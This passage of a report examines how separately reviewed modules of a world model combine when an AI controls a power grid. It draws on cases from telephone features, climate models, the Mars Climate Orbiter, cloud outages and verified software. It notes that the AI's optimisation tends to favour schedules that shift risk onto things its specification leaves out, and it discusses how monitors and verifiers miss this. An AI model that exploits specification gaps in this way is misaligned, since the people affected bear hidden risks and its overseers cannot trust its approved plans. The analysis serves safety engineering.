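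Stronger requirements can also exclude harmless modules. The UC Davis lecture describes strong noninterference, another property that survives composition. It allows secret outputs only in response to secret inputs, so it rules out a system that only copies public inputs to a secret output, even though that system produces no public output.

The other solution is to restrict how modules are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition if there is no feedback. According to the UC Davis lecture, it also survives feedback if a secret message between modules arrives only after the next public input or output. This resembles the one-step delay that makes circular contracts sound. But *Multilevel Security* notes that feedback is pervasive in real systems, and the grid model already has a loop between demand and price. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld,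 in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, found that the condition enforced by several practical tools, including Jif and SPARK Examiner, can fail when two programs that satisfy it run in parallel.

### Telephone features that defeat each other

Emergent behaviour was an everyday engineering problem for telephone companies. In the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let them add features to the basic service. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes the resulting software as a base system plus a series of feature modules, each usually with one coherent purpose.

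Suppose Alice uses call screening to block calls from her phone to Carol's, and Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. When Alice's phone dials Bob, the screening feature checks Bob's number, which isn't on the blocked list, and lets the call through. The forwarding feature then sends it to Carol. Both features have worked as their programmers intended, but Alice's phone is connected to the number she blocked.

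Engineers dealt with such cases mainly by working through them. A Bell Labs paper, *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), calls it a significant task to decide how a new feature should interact with the many existing ones, and recommends going through them feature by feature. For example, automatic callback, which rings a busy number again later, works on a line with call waiting only if another caller is already waiting.

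This method works for pairs, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A system with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Adding one more feature creates 100 new pairs and 4,950 new groups of three. Checking them all would undo much of the reduction in review work that modules are supposed to bring, since a new module would need thousands of reviews in combination with others as well as one of its own.

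Finding an interaction doesn't settle what to do about it either, because that depends on what the user wanted, which the code of the two features doesn't record. Alice may have blocked Carol's number because calls to it are expensive, and then a forwarded call that Bob pays for is no problem. But if she blocked it to stop her child from talking to Carol, the forwarded call is still a problem.

### Letting a verifier search the whole model

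People don't have to review the combinations themselves if a verifier checks the composite model. In the reachability example, the verifier would ignore the summaries, follow the actual links and find the path from a to z. Spera gives an algorithm for such a search whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, even with "and" conditions. It starts from the initial failures, adds everything that follows from them, and stops when nothing new appears.

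Listing all the dangerous combinations in advance is much harder. Suppose a hospital loses power only if 20 safeguards all fail, and each safeguard has two possible faults of its own, either of which disables it. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, different smallest combinations of faults that cut off the hospital. Checking whether one given combination is a smallest one is fast, because a program can run Spera's algorithm once on the full combination and once more with each fault left out in turn. Spera states that this check is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is likely to exist, but that can't be right unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

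Actual world models also contain quantities that change over time, which makes the search far larger. Ten modules with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 30 trillion years. Verifiers instead reason about many states at once. For instance, they can prove that demand never exceeds 900 MW without examining each lower value. AI has made such proofs much easier to obtain, but some composite models will still be too complex for any available method.

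That kind of failure is safe because the backup controller takes over whenever the verifier finds no proof. As the state space grows, the verifier will reject some schedules that are actually safe. This makes the AI less useful, but it doesn't make the grid more dangerous as long as operators insist on a proof. They will be tempted to accept simulations instead. If a dangerous combination of events occurs on one day in 100 million, a million simulated days have only about a 1% chance of including it.

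Secrecy is harder to verify than safety because the verifier has to compare runs. A common method is to examine two copies of the model side by side and look for a difference the public could see. This squares the number of joint states, from 10³⁰ to 10⁶⁰ in the example.

More computing power doesn't help with effects that the specification leaves out. Suppose the grid's specification mentions only hospitals, and the AI finds a cheaper schedule that overloads substation a on hot afternoons. The hospitals have other supplies, so the verifier correctly proves that they keep their power. The schedule goes ahead, and ambulance dispatch fails. The composite model contained the whole path to z, but the verifier didn't check z because the specification didn't mention it. The communications expert who reviewed module B knew that the dispatch system depended on the data centre, but had no reason to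 connect it with the substation.

Such omissions are more serious because the AI searches for good schedules. If shifting a risk from something the specification protects to something it doesn't mention saves money, the search tends to favor schedules that do so. A verifier that checks schedules only against the specification will approve them.

Adam and Dahleh's inequality suggests a partial remedy. A program could compute a summary of the composite model, compute what the modules' summaries imply when joined, and list the differences. For modules A and B, the only difference would be that a failure at a reaches z. The program could find this without a specification, and people could then decide whether ambulance dispatch needs protection. They would still have to choose what the summary covers. A summary that lists only failures would not reveal that a schedule keeps every line within its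 limits by making electricity unaffordable in one district.

The list could also be very long. With 100 outside points instead of two, it could contain up to 9,900 ordered pairs, and a program can't determine which of them matter to the people who live in the region.

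## What if modules interact in ways that no interface records?

A verifier could find the path from the substation to ambulance dispatch because every link was in one module or the other. A hidden coupling is a real interaction between the things two modules describe, but neither an interface nor the wiring records it. The composite model contains only what the modules and the wiring put into it, so a verifier can examine every state of the model without finding the coupling.

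### Two generators and one fuel tank

The simplest hidden coupling is a shared cause. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, and each fails to start in 1% of power cuts. A different reviewer checks each generator's module, and both correctly confirm the 1% figure. The composite model treats the failures as independent, so it calculates the probability that both fail as 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

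Nothing in the two reviews justifies that multiplication. If both generators draw on one fuel tank, contaminated fuel can stop them both. For two events with probabilities *p* and *q*, the separate figures establish only this:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(p, q)

Under these limits, called the Fréchet bounds, the chance that both generators fail can be anywhere from 0, if one always starts when the other fails, to 1%, if they only ever fail together. The composite model may therefore understate that chance by a factor of 100.

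In a less extreme case, suppose contaminated fuel stops both generators in 0.5% of power cuts, and each also fails by itself in about another 0.5%. Each reviewer still measures a 1% failure rate, but both generators fail together in about 0.5% of power cuts, 50 times as often as the model predicts. Each module's own error is zero, so the additive error bound, which assumes independent mechanisms, does not show this discrepancy.

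Hidden shared causes are most dangerous where engineers rely on backups, and adding backups widens the gap between the failure probability that assumes independence and the upper limit. With three generators, assuming independence gives a joint failure probability of one in a million, while the upper limit is still 1%. If the hospital needed both of its generators to work, a shared cause would hardly matter, because the chance that at least one fails is 1.99% if failures are independent and at most 2% if they aren't.

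Dalrymple and colleagues use the same multiplication to illustrate fault trees, which engineers use to calculate a system's failure rate from those of its parts. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². They suggest using fault trees for cars that detect objects with several kinds of sensor, and for groups of AI models that screen for malicious inputs. Independence is doubtful in both cases, because fog can impair a camera and a laser scanner at once, and an input that fools one AI model often fools others with similar training.

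Testing each generator separately doesn't measure how often they fail together, so operators have to test both at once. If they fail together 0.5% of the time, 100 joint tests still have a 61% chance of including no joint failure. At one test a month, those tests would take more than eight years.

### When the AI starts to act

Hidden causes also distort modules fitted to past records. Suppose the electricity price on ordinary evenings is €50 per megawatt-hour and demand is 800 MW. When a big football match is on television, demand at that price would be 950 MW, but the price rises to €60, customers cut their use by 5 MW for each extra euro, and demand settles at 900 MW. The model has no input for football. A module fitted to the records therefore predicts demand of 800 MW at €50 and 900 MW at €60, which is correct for every past evening.

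The AI then starts controlling the price by choosing how much battery power to release. To keep demand low, it holds the price at €50 every evening. On the next match evening, demand reaches 950 MW, which is 150 MW more than the module predicted and the most that the power-line module can handle.

An economist would object to a demand module in which demand rises with price. But a weaker hidden cause might only make customers look less sensitive to price than they are, so that demand appears to fall by 2 MW per euro instead of 5, and a reviewer could easily find that plausible.

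*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, conference paper, May 2027) analyses this problem, which arises when an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome in the data. In the records, the price is €50 only when there is no match. The price no longer indicates whether there is a match once the AI sets it. If one evening in five has a match, the probability of a match at €50 therefore rises from zero to 20%. In Song and Cai's linear model, the error is this shift multiplied by the strength of the unrecorded factor. Here that is 0.2 × 150 MW, so the module's prediction is 30 MW below the true average of 830 MW.

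They proved that the module's average squared error, once the agent acts, is at least the square of this gap. This holds even for the best predictor that unlimited records could produce, so more data of the same kind can't remove the error. Developers could remove it by collecting different data, either by recording the matches or by setting the price at random on some evenings and measuring the response.

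The error then spreads to other modules. Song and Cai calculate its size in another module by multiplying the strengths of the connections along each path to that module and adding the results. If the busiest line carries a fifth of demand, a 30 MW error in demand becomes a 6 MW error on that line. Suppose high demand also makes nearby batteries discharge, which takes 0.15 MW off the line for every extra megawatt of demand. This second path offsets 4.5 MW of the error, leaving 1.5 MW. If the batteries added the same amount to the load instead, the error would be 10.5 MW.

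### Searching for missing connections

Song and Cai also propose CausalCompose, a method that looks for connections between modules. Each module logs the agent's actions, the changes that follow, and events that could affect other modules. The modules share short summaries of these logs. CausalCompose looks for actions in one module that precede changes in another, and checks over repeated trials whether the changes go in the same direction after the same delay. It then uses the confirmed connections to predict the effects of new actions.

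The method comes with a guarantee. Let *q* be the probability that a trial includes the relevant action, and *r* the probability that the program then detects the effect. After *N* trials for each connection:

probability of missing any real connection ≤ number of real connections × e^(−Nqr)

With 50 connections and a *qr* of 0.1, testing each connection 86 times is enough to bring this below 1%. If *qr* is 0.0001, each connection must be tested about 85,000 times.

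The guarantee assumes that the trials are independent and that neither *q* nor *r* is zero for any real connection. Nobody will impose a lockdown to measure its effect on electricity demand, so in ordinary times *q* is zero for that connection and the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee also covers only missing connections, not false ones. In the theorem, one successful trial is enough to accept a connection. If coincidences pass the checks in 1% of trials, a given false connection has a 58% chance of being accepted within 86 trials.

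A more basic problem with treating the agent's ordinary actions as experiments is that a hidden factor can both prompt the agent to act and change another module. The change can then follow the action in the same direction and after the same delay every time, so the program would mistake a shared cause for a direct effect. Choosing actions at random avoids this, but on a real grid it means sometimes taking an action that the AI expects to be worse.

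The clearest evidence comes from a simulated system in which Song and Cai knew the true equations. As they increased the strength of the hidden factor from 0 to 1, the mean squared error of a model fitted to observations rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while that of a model with the true connections stayed at 0.040. When the models predicted further ahead, the gap between them grew from 1.3 to 4.8. With more trials, the score for finding connections rose from 0 to 0.89, where 1 means finding every real connection and no false ones. The evidence that errors grow along longer chains of modules is weaker, because the gap was 3.4 for a chain of length one, 4.1 for four, 3.3 for six and 4.2 for eight.

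Song and Cai then gave different world models to language-model agents and measured how often the agents completed tasks in simulated households, shops and airlines:

| World model | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Fitted to observed sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Given the true connections | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

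These results provide little evidence about hidden couplings. Agents that received the true connections did worse than those using CausalCompose in all three settings, so something other than knowing the connections must have affected the scores. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of agents with the true connections from 45% to 75%. Song and Cai advise treating the agent results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

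### Ranges instead of single probabilities

When nobody can run enough trials, designers can try to make the guarantee hold whatever the hidden couplings are. One way is to use a range in place of any probability that the evidence doesn't support. For the two generators, the composite model would give 0 to 1% instead of 0.01%.

That range is correct if both 1% figures are, but it may be too wide to use. Suppose public authorities allow at most a 0.1% chance that both generators fail in a power cut. The verifier can't confirm that the hospital meets this limit. Adding more generators with the same failure rate doesn't help, because the top of the range stays at 1%.

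To narrow the range, inspectors need evidence about the generators as a pair. If they establish that shared causes stop both in at most 0.05% of power cuts, and that all other failures are independent, the upper limit falls to about 0.06% and the hospital passes. Neither generator's module contains this evidence, so people reviewing the modules separately have no reason to collect it.

Ranges also don't show whether two modules depend on the same unknown. Suppose two districts have equal local supplies of power, and a cable between them evens out any difference in demand. Each district draws between 300 and 500 MW, depending on the share of homes with air conditioning, which nobody has measured. If the share must be the same in both districts, their demand is equal and the cable carries nothing. If the shares can differ, the cable may have to carry up to 100 MW. The two demand modules output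 the same ranges in both cases.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, studied this problem with a small programming language. A program can toss a fair coin, or draw from an urn that holds balls marked "true" and "false" in unknown proportions. Consider two programs:

- One program tosses a coin and draws from a single urn. It returns red if the ball says "true". Otherwise it returns green for heads and blue for tails.
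- The other program follows the same rules, but uses one urn for heads and a different urn for tails.

With a single urn, green and blue are always equally likely, but with two urns, red and blue can each have a 50% probability while green is impossible.

If the urns have no names, the language can distinguish these programs only by giving up some ordinary rules of programming. Liell-Cock and Staton proved this for languages in which programmers can swap unrelated lines, delete unused ones, and move a step that begins both branches of an "if" statement in front of it. They used these rules to turn one program into the other. The distinction is lost at an intermediate stage, where each branch contains its own draw and nothing specifies whether both draws use the same urn. The leading approach, which represents uncertainty by sets of probability distributions, doesn't follow all these rules,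 so the order in which two modules are combined can matter.

Liell-Cock and Staton name every unknown, and two draws with the same name refer to the same unknown. Steps that run one after another get separate names. If several modules depend on one unknown, the program therefore has to draw it once and pass the result to all of them, as the grid's modules should do with the weather. Liell-Cock and Staton proved that the resulting ranges are never wider than those of the earlier approach, and they can be narrower.

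Reviewers who don't know whether two unknowns are the same can safely give them different names, because the method allows for every possible relationship between differently named unknowns, including that they are always equal. This makes the results more cautious, so operators may have to reserve 100 MW on a cable that never carries any power.

This protection doesn't cover draws with known probabilities, which the language treats as independent. If each generator's module draws a failure with 1% probability, the composite model will multiply the two probabilities as before. To account for the shared fuel tank, someone has to replace the two draws with a joint description of both generators.

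### Letting people do anything within a set

Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people with a module that allows a set of possible behaviours. Such a module can cover couplings that nobody has thought of, because it makes no assumption about what might cause people to act together.

Suppose a region has 100,000 electric cars that charge at 7 kW each, and each has a 30% chance of charging at a given moment. If the owners act independently, the cars draw about 210 MW and almost never more than 215 MW. But if an app starts charging every car when a cheap tariff begins, they draw 700 MW. A module that allows each owner to charge or not at any time includes this possibility, even if it doesn't represent the app. Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA included AI systems that would search for the worst combination of such choices.

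If other demand is 600 MW, the worst total is 1,300 MW, far above the 950 MW that the power-line module can handle. No schedule will pass unless the AI can delay charging or find extra supply near the cars. Designers could shrink the set by assuming that at most half the cars charge at once, but the app would make that assumption false. A physical limit on the chargers in each district would better justify a smaller set.

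The set also covers only the behaviour it describes. A module that includes owners charging their cars at any time may still omit owners who sell power from their car batteries back to the grid. Those sales could reverse the flow of power on some lines.

### Watching for observations the model rules out

Ammann also wants ARIA's tools to support run-time monitoring. A monitor can detect an anomaly without identifying the coupling that caused it. If a lockdown changed the pattern of electricity demand over several days, the monitor could detect the change and hand control to a backup, even if nobody had connected epidemics with electricity demand.

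Monitoring works less well when modules are very permissive. If the car module allows any total from 0 to 700 MW, no reading in that range can contradict it. Modules that give probabilities also rarely rule anything out completely. In the generator model, a joint failure is unlikely but possible. Suppose an operator believes there is a 1% chance of a shared cause that would raise the joint failure rate from 0.01% to 0.5%. After one joint failure, the operator should raise that 1% to about 34%, which is a strong warning but comes only after the hospital has lost both generators.

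A more sensitive monitor would give earlier warnings but also more false alarms. If it takes a reading every five minutes and 1% of readings cause a false alarm, it will hand control to the backup unnecessarily about three times a day.

In their self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a smaller safety specification and its own world model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. Under Dalrymple's plan, a backup does its task less well in return for guarantees that cover more situations. On the grid, each handover to the backup might mean running expensive power stations that the AI would have left off.

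A hidden coupling can also link the backup to the main controller. If both get their readings through the phone mast that depends on substation a, a failure at the substation will leave the backup without data when operators need it.

### Keeping things physically apart

Engineers can also try to prevent couplings instead of modelling them. The hospital could put its generators in different buildings, give each its own fuel tank, and use engines from different manufacturers. An inspector could check this arrangement without knowing how either generator works. But separation removes only the shared causes of failure that someone has thought of. For example, one supplier might still fill both tanks from the same contaminated delivery.

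Physical effects can also cross boundaries that a proof assumes will hold. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row of memory cells so often that electrical interference changes the contents of neighbouring rows. The program may have no permission to write to those rows, so a proof about the software can assume that they stay unchanged.

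Their proposed defence is to verify the hardware as well, starting with simple sensors, memory devices and processors. Each would have a physics-based proof that it meets its specification, and a protocol would reveal any failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine these devices into larger systems and verify each combination.

Separation costs money, and it can remove useful connections along with dangerous ones. Two regions that share a power line can help each other when a power station breaks down, but a fault in one can also affect the other. Some connections can't be cut, because customers in every district respond to the same weather, prices and news. Physical barriers are therefore more practical between machines than between people. Engineers can also test these barriers by attacking the equipment on one side and checking whether the other side keeps working.

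## What happened when separately checked parts were joined?

Scientists and engineers have long joined parts that different teams checked separately. Climate modelling is the closest precedent for a modular world model, because its modules also describe real mechanisms that influence each other. The atmosphere heats and cools the ocean, and sea surface temperature affects the atmosphere.

### Climate models that drifted

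Researchers first coupled models of the atmosphere and the ocean in the late 1960s and early 1970s. For decades afterwards, models that seemed to simulate today's climate well on their own tended to drift when joined. The simulated sea might grow steadily warmer or saltier, although nothing in the simulation had changed to cause it. *Adjusting to Policy Expectations in Climate Change Modeling* (Shackley, Risbey and colleagues, 1999) reports that this drift could be larger than the response to greenhouse gases that the model was meant to predict.

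The separate tests had hidden the cause. To test an atmosphere model alone, modellers gave it the observed temperatures of the sea surface, which more or less forced it to produce realistic air temperatures. To test an ocean model alone, they pulled its surface temperature towards the observed value with an artificial flow of heat:

heat flow into the ocean = k × (observed temperature − simulated temperature)

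Here *k* sets the strength of the pull. If the simulated temperature is exactly right, this heat flow is zero, but the real ocean gains heat in some regions and loses it in others. An ocean model tested this way therefore can't have both the right temperature and the right heat flow. Modellers usually chose a strong pull, so the temperature looked right and the heat flow was wrong. In the coupled model, the atmosphere supplied the heat instead, and the ocean settled at a different temperature.

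Two of Shackley's co-authors applied a stricter test to atmosphere models, checking the heat flows instead of the temperatures, and found gross errors. But according to the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, even a heat imbalance far too small to show up in the observations is enough to make a coupled model drift. An extra 1 watt per square metre, for example, would warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by about 0.8 °C in a decade if nothing offset it. A reviewer who compared the atmosphere module with measurements would have had no grounds to reject it for an error that small.

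Many groups dealt with drift by inserting a correction, called a flux adjustment, between the modules. At the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in Princeton, modellers ran the atmosphere alone and recorded how much heat and moisture it delivered at each place in each season. They ran the ocean alone and recorded how much it needed to stay realistic. In the coupled model, they added the difference at every place, every year. The correction matched no physical process, and it created or destroyed heat and water.

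The IPCC's *Working Group I* assessment of 2001 also reports that the adjustments were often as big as the annual mean flows they corrected. In many regions those flows are tens of watts per square metre, while doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds only about 4. Locally, a correction could therefore be ten times as large as the effect under study, although corrections in different regions partly cancelled. The method's inventors had justified it on the condition that the adjustments were small. None of the 19 climate scientists in Shackley and colleagues' survey reported testing that condition.

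Adjusted models matched present sea temperatures better than unadjusted ones because modellers had chosen the adjustments for that purpose. The IPCC warned that the adjustments disguised systematic errors and might distort a model's response to greenhouse gases. A world model corrected in this way could fit every past record and still mispredict the effects of a new action.

Later models did without the adjustments because their modules improved. Mitchell, Ingram and colleagues reported in *Simulations of Present and Future Climate Using a Coupled Ocean-Atmosphere GCM* that a model from the UK's Hadley Centre ran for 700 years with negligible surface drift. The IPCC credited better treatment of heat in both the atmosphere and the ocean. About half the coupled models it assessed in 2001 needed no adjustment, and by 2007 IPCC authors wrote that nearly all had abandoned it. Some drift remained.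 *Climate Drift in the CMIP3 Models* found that it was usually small in global averages but mattered more at smaller scales.

Modellers still tune the coupled model by changing uncertain constants, such as those that govern clouds, until its output matches observations. The final tuning of one French model took more than three years, with repeated changes to the individual modules. Some critics called such tuning an implicit flux adjustment. If modellers set a cloud constant to offset an error in the ocean, a reviewer can no longer treat it as an estimate about clouds, because it was chosen to make this atmosphere work with this ocean. Shackley and colleagues consider tuning defensible as long as each constant stays within the range that evidence allows. A reviewer can check this module by module, but two errors can still cancel each other while every constant is within its range.

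Some of this history has recurred, much faster, with machine-learned climate modules. *SamudrACE* (2025) describes a learned atmosphere and a learned ocean whose surface temperature errors grew when developers joined them. The developers then retrained the ocean while it was connected to the atmosphere, which they kept fixed, and the typical error fell from 2.3 °C to 0.4 °C. Most of the gain came after a single pass through the training data. Retraining changed the ocean module that had passed the separate tests, so any review of the old version does not apply to the new one.

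Separately built parts can sometimes be joined without retraining. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) joined a learned atmosphere to an ocean model based on physical equations, changed only the treatment of sea ice, and obtained a model that was stable for at least a century. But stability is a weak test. *FASST* (Aggarwal, Watson-Parris and Chapman, 2026) coupled a learned atmosphere and learned sea ice to a physical ocean for 140 simulated years. The average sea surface temperature was within 0.05 °C of the reference model's, but El Niño, an irregular warming of the tropical Pacific caused by interaction between the ocean and atmosphere, was about 40% too weak. Someone who checked only the average temperature would have missed this error in the interaction that coupling is supposed to capture.

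### A spacecraft that broke its interface document

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999, minutes after the engine fired to put it into orbit. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a program on the ground that calculated the effect of small thruster firings. The program gave its results in pound-seconds, but the navigation software treated them as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated every firing by that factor. They had planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 km above Mars at its closest point, but it passed at about 57 km, and it could not survive below 80 km.

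The accident has become a standard example of a bad interface, but the interface document was correct. It specified newton-seconds, and the software on board the spacecraft complied with it. Only the ground program did not. A careful module-level review would therefore have been enough to catch the fault, along with several other checks:

- A test with a thruster firing of known strength would have given a result 4.45 times too small. The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program from end to end.
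- If the file had carried its units in a form that software could read, the navigation program could have rejected it automatically.
- The spacecraft calculated the same velocity changes correctly and sent them to Earth. The navigators learned of these figures only long after launch, so they did not compare them with the ground program's early on.
- Within a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, the team saw signs that they understated the firings. Staff discussed the problem by email instead of using the formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

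In NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, emphasised the failure to recognise and correct a simple error.

Monitoring the whole system was a poor substitute for these checks. The navigators measured the spacecraft's speed along the line of sight from Earth, but most of the thrust pushed it sideways. The wrong figures therefore had little effect on the measurements, even though they changed the predicted path a great deal. A monitor on the electricity grid could have the same weakness if it measured total demand but not the load on the line about to fail.

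Engineers made the fault worse by dropping a plan to flip the spacecraft every day, which they had decided was unnecessary. The flips were meant to cancel the turning caused by sunlight on the spacecraft's lopsided solar panel. Nobody told the navigators about the change, and the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as they expected. A reviewer who had judged the ground program's errors tolerable under the old plan would have needed to reassess them.

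### Cloud services that misread each other

In cloud computing, the parts are whole systems that different teams develop, such as one that stores files and another that analyses them. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) studied failures in which each system meets its own specification but the two were built on conflicting assumptions about how they interact. The accident at Mars, which they call a classic case, doesn't quite fit this definition, because the ground program violated its specification.

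The researchers first read 55 public incident reports: 20 recent reports each from Google and Microsoft, and all 15 summaries that Amazon had published. They attributed 11 incidents, or 20%, to interactions. These lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, and eight also disrupted other services. The reports contained few technical details, so the researchers relied on judgement to classify the incidents.

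In one of the Google incidents, a monitoring program that was no longer in use reported that the company's user-identification system was using zero resources. A second system, which allots computing capacity, took the zero as the expected load and cut the identification system's share. The resulting outage spread to YouTube and Gmail. Zero was a valid number, but the capacity system treated a missing reading as a lack of demand. The grid's demand module could do the same with a zero from a broken meter.

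To learn more about causes, Tang and colleagues turned to seven widely used open-source systems. They found 1,428 serious, resolved problem reports that mentioned at least two of the systems, read a random 360 of them, and identified 120 interaction failures:

| What the systems disagreed about | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 61 | A storage system gives compressed files a size of −1, and the program that reads them rejects negative sizes |
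| Configuration and monitoring | 39 | One system silently ignores or overwrites a setting meant for the other |
| Control, such as requests for resources | 20 | One system assumes an instant reply, and the other takes longer |

In an example of the last kind, the data-processing system Flink requested computing capacity every half-second and added its unmet requests to each new one. When the system that grants capacity took longer than half a second to respond, the requests grew past 4,000 and overloaded it. Each system's behavior was reasonable on its own, but together they formed a feedback loop with a gain above 1.

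Contracts of the kind Benveniste and colleagues recommend could have prevented many of these failures, since a contract can state that a size of −1 is possible or that a reply may take a second. But someone has to think of including such details. Most of the data failures involved basics such as names, addresses and formats, and 18 of the 61 arose from a false assumption about the other system. Tables, which have a complicated structure, accounted for 35 of the data failures, while simple key-value pairs accounted for none. This is some evidence for simple interfaces, although the study doesn't establish how often the systems exchanged each kind of data.

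Dividing a system into smaller parts doesn't remove the problem. In *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, a 2024 talk, Xu and Sun observed that as cloud subsystems become smaller and simpler, the interactions between them become more complex and varied. Small modules make a world model easier to read, but they also move more of its content into the connections between modules.

### Verified programs with unverified edges

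Proofs can make the modules themselves much more reliable. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each makes several computers act as one reliable service, and each came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, tested it under harsh conditions, and found 16 bugs:

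- Eleven were in the "shim layer", which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- Two were in the specifications.
- Three were in the tools that check the proofs.

They found none in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on a result. These are notoriously hard to program correctly.

Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the surroundings. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them, so an old update could arrive twice and overwrite a newer one. Verdi assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it didn't. Both proofs were correct, but their assumptions were false, as in the grid model when real demand exceeds the demand module's guarantee.

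The other bugs were rarer but affected the checking itself. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that filters out duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. In another case, a build tool reported success whenever the proof-checking program crashed, so even a program that asserted something false could pass. A modular world model would depend on the same kind of tools to check its contracts and wiring.

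The verified code could also fail, because the proof did not cover memory use. One function generated from verified code in Verdi ran out of memory and crashed when a computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the 11 shim bugs because the fault lay in the conditions under which the function ran.

The researchers' comparison with ordinary software gives only moderate support for verification. Four widely used systems without proofs had 555 known bugs from one year, 12 of them in the protocol. Most of the 555 were in features that the prototypes lacked. In the comparable parts, which handle communication, recovery, record-keeping and the protocol, 12 of 58 bugs were in the protocol. If the 11 bugs in the prototypes had followed the same pattern, there would still be about an 8% chance of finding none in the protocol. The two samples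 were also collected differently, since users and developers had reported the bugs in the ordinary systems, and the researchers warn against comparing the totals.

### A helicopter with enforced separation

The US defence research agency DARPA got a better result by restricting the interactions. Its programme High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, aimed to protect vehicles from hackers. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

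Instead of trying to verify all the software, the developers divided it into compartments that run on seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what every other program can reach. seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, and seL4's developers had proved that the code meets its specification. Further proofs established that a program can read or change only the memory it has permission to use. On the helicopter, ordinary unverified software for the camera ran in one compartment and critical software in others. seL4 let compartments exchange data only through channels that the designers had declared. If its proofs and assumptions hold, the software can't contain an undeclared connection.

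DARPA hired professional attackers to test this. They had easily taken over the original quadcopter. After the developers rebuilt its software, the attackers spent six weeks on it with full access to the source code and failed. For the helicopter, DARPA gave them control of the camera's compartment, as if they had already broken in, and they could not get out of it or disrupt the flight. In a final demonstration in February 2017, malicious camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter in flight. According to seL4's developers, the attack compromised some subsystems, but the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

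A few weeks of failed attacks don't prove that no attack would work. The proofs assumed that the hardware worked correctly and did not cover secrets leaking through the timing of a program's actions. The attackers were also trying to seize or disrupt the vehicle, so the test provides little evidence about faults in the messages that compartments were allowed to exchange. seL4 would have delivered the Mars orbiter's thruster file, because the file came from an authorised program through an authorised channel.

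The result is even harder to transfer to world models, because HACMS separated the working parts of a vehicle, whereas the modules of a world model only describe things. Running the demand and price modules in separate seL4 compartments would prevent either program from tampering with the other, but it would not change how customers and markets in the region influence each other.

### Weak connections or unexamined ones?

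Most of the software faults in these cases were at or near a connection, but that doesn't prove that connections are harder to get right than modules. Suppose connecting code makes up 5% of a system and has as many faults per line as the rest. If reviewers remove 99% of the faults in the modules and never check the connections, 84% of the remaining faults will be in the connections.

Only 6% of the integration tests for Spark, a cloud data-processing system, involved any of the other systems it depends on. When Tang and colleagues wrote simple tests that stored data with Spark or Hive, a database system, and read it back through various routes, they found 15 discrepancies, even though developers had already fixed many such problems. They also report that more than half of the fixes in their sample were in connecting modules, which make up less than 5% of the code. But they had selected the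 sample for interaction failures, so we can't conclude from this that connecting code has more faults overall.

The verified prototypes are the best evidence that the modules were sound. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs, though they spent more than eight months on their study and looked specifically for such bugs. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had no shim bugs. This suggests that connections can be reliable too if developers verify them or use fewer of them.

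In climate models, by contrast, the modules themselves had faults, which stayed hidden as long as each module was run with observations in place of the other's output. A module of a world model is more like an ocean model than a verified protocol, because its quality depends on how well it describes something outside the computer. When a composite world model goes wrong, the cause may well be a fault inside a module that passed its review, and a correction at the interface could hide that fault.

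None of these studies can show how often joining parts goes wrong. Companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents, and few people write about two systems that worked together without trouble. Tang and colleagues left out minor problems, and 74% of the failures they found involved crashes or similar breakdowns, which users notice more readily than a wrong number. They found no failures in which an overload continues after its trigger has gone, possibly because operators rarely report these to developers. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool that searches for such self-sustaining failures, in which a fault spreads across components. Selection bias also favours HACMS, a prominent demonstration whose sponsor wanted it to succeed.

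The climate record is less selective, because researchers compared the main coupled models systematically, including those that performed badly. In the mid-1990s, most of them could not hold a stable climate close to the present one without artificial corrections. Seven of the 17 models in one list used flux adjustments, and some of the others used different constraints, such as pulling the deep ocean back towards observations. Specialists had built these modules on well-understood physics and tested them against decades of data. The demand and price modules would have less theory behind them, so their developers should expect at least as much trouble when they first run the two together.

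## Can reviewers and automatic checks catch a wrong module?

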